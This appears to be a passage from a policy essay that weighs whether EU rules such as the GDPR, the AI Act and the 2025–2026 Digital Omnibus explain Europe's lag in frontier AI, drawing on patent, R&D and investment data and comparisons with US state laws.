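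The bigger problem is the measure of regulation, an OECD index of product-market rules that covers areas such as barriers to starting a business and state control of companies. It was not designed to measure the burden of the GDPR or the AI Act, and a country can score well on it while enforcing data protection strictly. The 1.7 percent figure is decent evidence that ordinary product-market rules explain little of the R&D gap, but it provides hardly any evidence about digital law.

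Tomić and Dragičević test the digital laws separately, using patent applications. AI applications from the EU were 98 percent higher in 2021 than the average for the previous five years, compared with 79 percent for the United States. But 2021 is the only year they treat as coming after the laws, and the AI Act was then still a draft without duties for models. Patents are also a poor guide to frontier AI, because a carmaker can patent many uses of neural networks without training a large model, and a lab can keep its best methods secret.

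The patent results for the GDPR are mixed. Applications for privacy technology grew by 23 percent in the EU and 47 percent in the United States. Among patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three, however, growth was 71 percent in the EU and 44 percent in the United States. Tomić and Dragičević treat these international patents as higher in quality, but the growth could also reflect changes in cross-border cooperation, which is easier for European teams than for American ones.

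They also dispute the idea of a European brain drain, because European applicants file more AI patents with American inventors than American applicants file with European inventors. But the records classify inventors by where they live, so a researcher who has moved from Munich to San Francisco counts as American. This test would therefore miss the people critics worry about.

Their simplest evidence is more convincing. The gap in R&D spending grew gradually, from 0.82 percent of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 percent in 2023, and did not widen faster when any of the laws arrived. European business R&D in digital services stayed at 15 to 18 percent of the American level from 2010 to 2022, with no visible change in 2018, when the GDPR took effect. Those numbers could hide a small effect of the GDPR, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of a gap that was already so wide.

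### Money and computing power

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $20.9 billion in Europe, a ratio of about 14 to 1. For generative AI, the category closest to frontier labs, the ratio was 51 to 1. American investment grew by 160 percent in a year and European investment by 7 percent.

A few large deals account for much of this. OpenAI raised 40 billion dollars in March 2025, nearly twice what all European AI companies raised that year. In September, Anthropic raised 13 billion dollars, and Mistral announced a round of 1.7 billion euros, or about 2 billion dollars, led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Sales differ even more. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, which draws on the same Stanford report, gives annual revenue of about 25 billion dollars for OpenAI, 19 billion for Anthropic and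 less than half a billion for Mistral. A lab with that little revenue has to pay for its training runs almost entirely with outside funding.

Europe has less venture capital overall than the United States, and a smaller share of it goes to AI. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), American venture capital totalled 1.33 trillion euros between 2020 and 2025, of which 34 percent went to AI. Europe had 252 billion euros and put 18 percent into AI. That is roughly 450 billion euros for AI in the United States and 45 billion in Europe. If Europe had also put 34 percent into AI, its AI total would have been about 86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American one. Fear of AI rules might help explain why AI gets a smaller share in Europe, but it can't explain why Europe has so little venture capital for everything else.

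Public spending has not made up the difference. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, and about $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants.

The EU now plans to pay for more computing power. Its leaders held their first summit devoted to AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that seven planned "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, should mobilise around 30 billion euros. She estimated that Europe needs at least 500 billion euros for its wider technological independence and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

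The gigafactories have barely started. In *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, Stanciuc (2026) blames a dispute between member states over the EU's 2028–2034 budget. Citing Politico, Chen (2026) reports in *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* that shortly before the summit, the EU body in charge extended the deadline for proposals for the second time because governments needed longer to finish their budget procedures. The AI Act, the GDPR and the DMA did not cause these delays. Even on schedule, the programme would be small by American standards. OpenAI has agreed to buy 300 billion dollars of cloud computing from Oracle over five years, so it expects to spend nearly twice the whole gigafactory budget every year with one supplier.

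The measured cost of the GDPR, 1.6 billion dollars, is about 0.6 percent of the 265 billion dollar transatlantic gap in private AI investment in 2025. This gives only a sense of scale, because the GDPR figure covers all kinds of start-ups before 2020, while the investment gap covers only AI in a boom year.

It is fairer to compare the GDPR's estimated cost with the venture investment gap in the earlier period. Jia and colleagues give average venture investment over the past decade as 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. For an EU economy of about 16 trillion dollars in 2018, that difference comes to 80 billion dollars a year. The GDPR's estimated cost is 2 percent of this amount.

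Even this could understate the damage, because early losses compound. A start-up that failed to raise its first round in 2018 couldn't raise a bigger one in 2023, and its staff did not go on to found other companies. Frontier labs are also so rare that losing even one would matter a great deal, and an average over thousands of deals can't show whether Europe lost one.

### Does regulation drive the money away?

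Critics can reply, with some justification, that capital is scarce in Europe because regulation deters investors. The GDPR studies found that American investors in particular pulled back, and Europe's largest AI companies depend on foreign money. EU investors provide most of the funding in early rounds, but their share falls to 26 percent in AI deals above 25 million euros, according to the European Commission. Most of the late-stage money comes from the United States and Britain. A law that puts off American investors could therefore do the most harm when a lab needs to pay for larger training runs.

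But the effect is much too small to explain the gap. Undoing a 20 percent fall would raise the affected investment by a quarter, while American AI companies raise fourteen times as much as European ones. Jia and colleagues count 137 American venture funds of more than a billion dollars since 2013 and only 11 in the EU. That shortage also has causes other than the GDPR, because large funds raise much of their money from pension funds, insurers and other large institutions, whose investment choices the GDPR does not govern.

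American venture firms led Mistral's first two funding rounds in 2023, and the company announced the second within days of the political agreement on the AI Act. Investors who believed in the team evidently did not find the new law prohibitive, which is awkward for critics of EU regulation. But one success is weak evidence about companies that never got an offer.

Britain, which has neither the AI Act nor the DMA, offers a partial test. If those laws were the main obstacle, Britain's AI industry should have pulled ahead of the rest of Europe's, and there is little sign that it has. Tomić and Dragičević find that AI patents grew by 51 percent in Britain and 87 percent in the EU. Britain did attract more private AI investment than any EU country in 2025, with $5.9 billion against $4.4 billion for France and $3.9 billion for Germany. That is about $85 per person in Britain and $64 in France,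 compared with roughly $840 in the United States.

Britain's lead is also long-standing, but it has been shrinking. According to Stanford HAI's totals, Britain attracted two and a half times as much private AI investment as France from 2013 to 2024, but only about a third more in 2025. One large French funding round can change these numbers a lot, so the narrowing may not last.

The test is only partial because Britain kept its own version of the GDPR, and Jia and colleagues count it among the countries the law affected. British companies must also follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU. Brexit made it harder for them to hire Europeans and reach European customers, which could hide a benefit from lighter rules. Still, London had a leading AI lab before Brexit and both laws. DeepMind's founders started it there in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, four years before the GDPR applied.

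## What did the Digital Omnibus change for frontier AI?

The EU has begun to relax some of the laws critics complain about, so we may eventually see whether lighter rules produce stronger labs. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, has two parts. The first amends the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, but it leaves the duties of frontier labs almost unchanged. The second would amend the GDPR and other laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It concerns training data, where the case against EU law is stronger, but Parliament has not yet agreed on its position.

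### How the Commission came to propose a delay

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Start-up founders and investors made a similar request around the same time. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered, "There is no stop the clock." The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a month later.

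Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules in September. The European Commission, after resisting a pause for four months, proposed one on 19 November in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The official reason, given in the preamble of the adopted law (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), was that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

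The US government was also pressing the EU. Vice-President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation" of AI at a Paris summit in February 2025, and in August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. This pressure may have made the Commission more willing to act, but its main targets were the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, and the Omnibus amends neither. The missing standards and European companies' complaints are enough to explain the delay.

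Brando Benifei had objected to an earlier attempt to soften the Act. In March 2025 he and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the Commission about a draft code of practice for model developers. The draft made it voluntary to assess some risks, such as those to fundamental rights and democracy. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law in this way. This dispute concerned frontier models, unlike most of the later one.

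Trade unions, consumer organisations and many civil-society groups called the Omnibus the greatest step backwards for digital fundamental rights (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Commission did no comprehensive impact assessment beforehand, according to Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*. Lokke Moerel, a privacy lawyer and law professor, argued that the proposals on AI training "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, the technologist Robin Berjon found a few real simplifications in the data part, but more provisions that would work against the Commission's own aims.

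Virkkunen said in November 2025 that start-ups and small businesses were "held back by layers of rigid rules" and that users' fundamental rights would "remain fully protected". The Commission said the Digital Omnibus would save 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That saving is for businesses of every kind, and even if AI developers received all of it, it would be less than half of what Anthropic raised in a single round in September 2025.

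### What the AI part changed

Parliament approved the AI part of the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. Legislators fixed the dates instead, which gives companies more certainty.

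For frontier labs, the parts of the AI Act that the Omnibus left alone matter more than the parts it changed. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. It does change one paragraph on codes of practice, removing the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. Developers can rely on an adequate code to show that they comply.

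The AI Office gained more from the Digital Omnibus than the labs did. It already supervised models, and it is now also the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT, while a Dutch company that builds a product on OpenAI's model usually answers to a Dutch authority. The AI Office also took over supervision of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include products covered by other safety laws and some systems used by banks, courts and police.

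This removes some of the fragmentation that Dragoș Tudorache complained about, but it gives labs a stronger regulator. When it supervises these systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and make a company's promises binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover.

Smaller firms got simpler paperwork, priority access to supervised test environments and lower maximum fines. The Omnibus extended several of these benefits to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. But the simpler paperwork is for high-risk systems, and the fines for model developers are in a separate article that legislators did not change. A young lab gets little from these changes unless it also sells a high-risk product.

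The Omnibus was meant to reduce companies' duties, but it also added a ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the maker has no reasonable safeguards against it, which gives labs that offer image generation in Europe a new duty.

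### Which of these duties apply to a frontier lab?

| Duty | Who has to comply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Companies that make or use them, often a lab's customers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Written agreements to give makers of high-risk systems the help they need | Suppliers, including labs | Postponed to the same dates, but now names AI models and carries fines |
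| Marking AI-generated content | Makers of generative systems, including labs | Postponed by four months, to 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | Makers and users of such systems, including labs | New |
| Documentation, copyright policy and training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Developers of models with systemic risk | Unchanged |

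The long postponements mostly help AI labs' customers. A bank that wants to use a language model to assess loan applications has longer to prepare, and it may buy more AI in the meantime. That could bring Mistral some revenue, but American labs sell to the same customers, so the delay gives European labs no particular advantage.

Only two of the postponed duties apply to labs as suppliers of models or makers of generative products. They cover contracts with makers of high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content. The four-month extension for marking has already ended. In July 2025, companies asked for a two-year pause on the model duties, but they did not get any pause.

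### Who signed the code of practice?

Labs can show that they comply with the remaining duties by following the general-purpose AI code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

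Mistral, a small European lab, signed the code, while the American giant Meta refused. One would expect the reverse if fixed compliance costs were the main problem, which suggests that Mistral found the duties bearable and that Meta's refusal had little to do with what it could afford. But Mistral had asked for a pause in the same month, so its signature doesn't mean that it liked the law. A company that refuses the code still has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them, so signing may have been the cheapest option for a lab that wanted European customers. Meta has continued to launch AI products in the EU since refusing.

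### How different are the American rules?

American labs now have comparable duties at home. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law starts at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

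EU law is still stricter in most respects. California makes a lab publish its own safety framework and follow it, while the AI Act requires the lab to reduce systemic risks and lets a regulator judge whether it has done enough. The maximum EU fine for model developers is at least 15 million euros, compared with 1 million dollars for a first violation in New York. The Act also requires a copyright policy, though California has a separate law on disclosing training data. But Illinois goes further than the EU on audits, and New York's reporting deadline is shorter than most of those in the EU code, which range from two to 15 days depending on the harm.

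Critics have a better argument about the thresholds. The main duties in California and New York apply to developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and California's law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of that, regardless of the developer's revenue. Mistral's revenue is less than 500 million dollars in Stanford HAI's figures, so it would avoid the heaviest state duties. The Omnibus could have added a revenue test for model developers, which would have helped young European labs more than anything it did for small firms.

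### What would the data part change?

The Commission proposed two main changes for AI developers. The first concerned the definition of personal data. Information would no longer count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another company could do so. For example, if a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and kept the key, a lab that received the records without the key might be able to use them without the GDPR applying. This technique, called pseudonymisation, is useful for structured records but would help much less with web text, which often contains names throughout.

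The second change was a new article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Both proposals soon ran into trouble in the Council:

- In February 2026 a leaked draft dropped the new definition. The EU's data protection authorities had criticised it shortly before, warning that it was "likely to increase legal uncertainty", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports.
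- In April a second draft rejected the article on legitimate interest as well, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.
- In September the Irish presidency of the Council brought AI training back in a proposal that leaked to the privacy group noyb (noyb's *KI*).
- On 21 October the Council agreed its position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

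Businesses had been as unhappy with the spring drafts as privacy groups were with the original. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that most of the reforms had moved into explanatory passages and regulators' guidance, which do not bind companies or courts as the law does. The Swedish employers' confederation urged governments to stop the diluted proposal (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*).

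The October text keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation. As Rudl explains, it would let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interest, and people would keep the right to object. The legal ground would still be Article 6 of the GDPR.

A clause allowing AI training on the ground of legitimate interest may not change much. The European Data Protection Board had already accepted this as a possible ground in 2024. Emerging Europe's *Personal data, breach reporting, and AI governance* covers an opinion in which the authorities questioned, for that reason, whether AI needs its own clause. A company would still have to pass the same three-step test. The digital rights network EDRi fears that the clause would create a presumption that large-scale data reuse is acceptable (EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*). Labs would want that presumption because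 it would make an authority less likely to stop a training run. Without it, they would mainly gain a firmer legal basis than the Board's opinion.

The Council's provisions on sensitive data may help a lab more. The GDPR normally forbids the use of data about people's health, politics or religion, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A large collection of web text inevitably contains some of this data. White reports that the Council would allow its use in AI training under new safeguards, which could remove a legal risk that a lab can't eliminate by filtering.

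None of this is law yet. Members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy (noyb's *Ranking*). In October, Parliament expected to agree on its position in February 2027, but by early December it had paused talks because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split (Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*). Parliament can't begin negotiating with the Council until it has a position.

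### Would strict data rules leave Europe dependent on foreign AI?

In November 2026, 16 business associations warned that strict data rules would leave Europe reliant on foreign AI. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, summarising the Financial Times' report, said Europe's own laws could leave its companies unable to compete with American and Chinese developers (ПРАЙМ's *Европа рискует проиграть гонку ИИ из-за собственных законов, пишет FT* (2026)).

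The associations have a point, because the GDPR can affect a lab in Paris earlier than one abroad. But a lab with better access to data would still need the money for a frontier training run.

Privacy campaigners had already attacked the idea that looser rules would make Europe more independent. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a large American-led lobbying effort, supported by Germany and Ireland, and argues that it would damage Europe's digital independence as well as privacy if it succeeded. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations".

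Duffy's point about independence seriously weakens the associations' argument. The change would apply to every company covered by the GDPR, and those with the most European personal data would gain the most. Meta and Google have far more of it than any European lab, so Mistral might get safer access to web text and still fall further behind them.

### Can the reform show whether regulation was the problem?

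The delay to the high-risk rules is a poor test of whether regulation holds back European labs. Those duties had not started when legislators postponed them, and they mostly apply to a lab's customers. If European labs grow quickly before December 2027, the cause could be a large funding round or new data centres. Critics of the regulation can attribute slower growth to the duties for models, which still apply.

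A change in training-data law would be a better test, because it would affect something every lab does. Researchers could compare how long companies wait to train and launch models in the EU and in Britain, before and after the change. They could also check whether early funding rises more for European labs that depend on personal data than for other European AI companies, and make the same comparison in the United States. Shorter delays would be fairly good evidence that the old rules had slowed products down. Learning anything about frontier labs would take longer, because Europe has so few that one large investment could determine the result.
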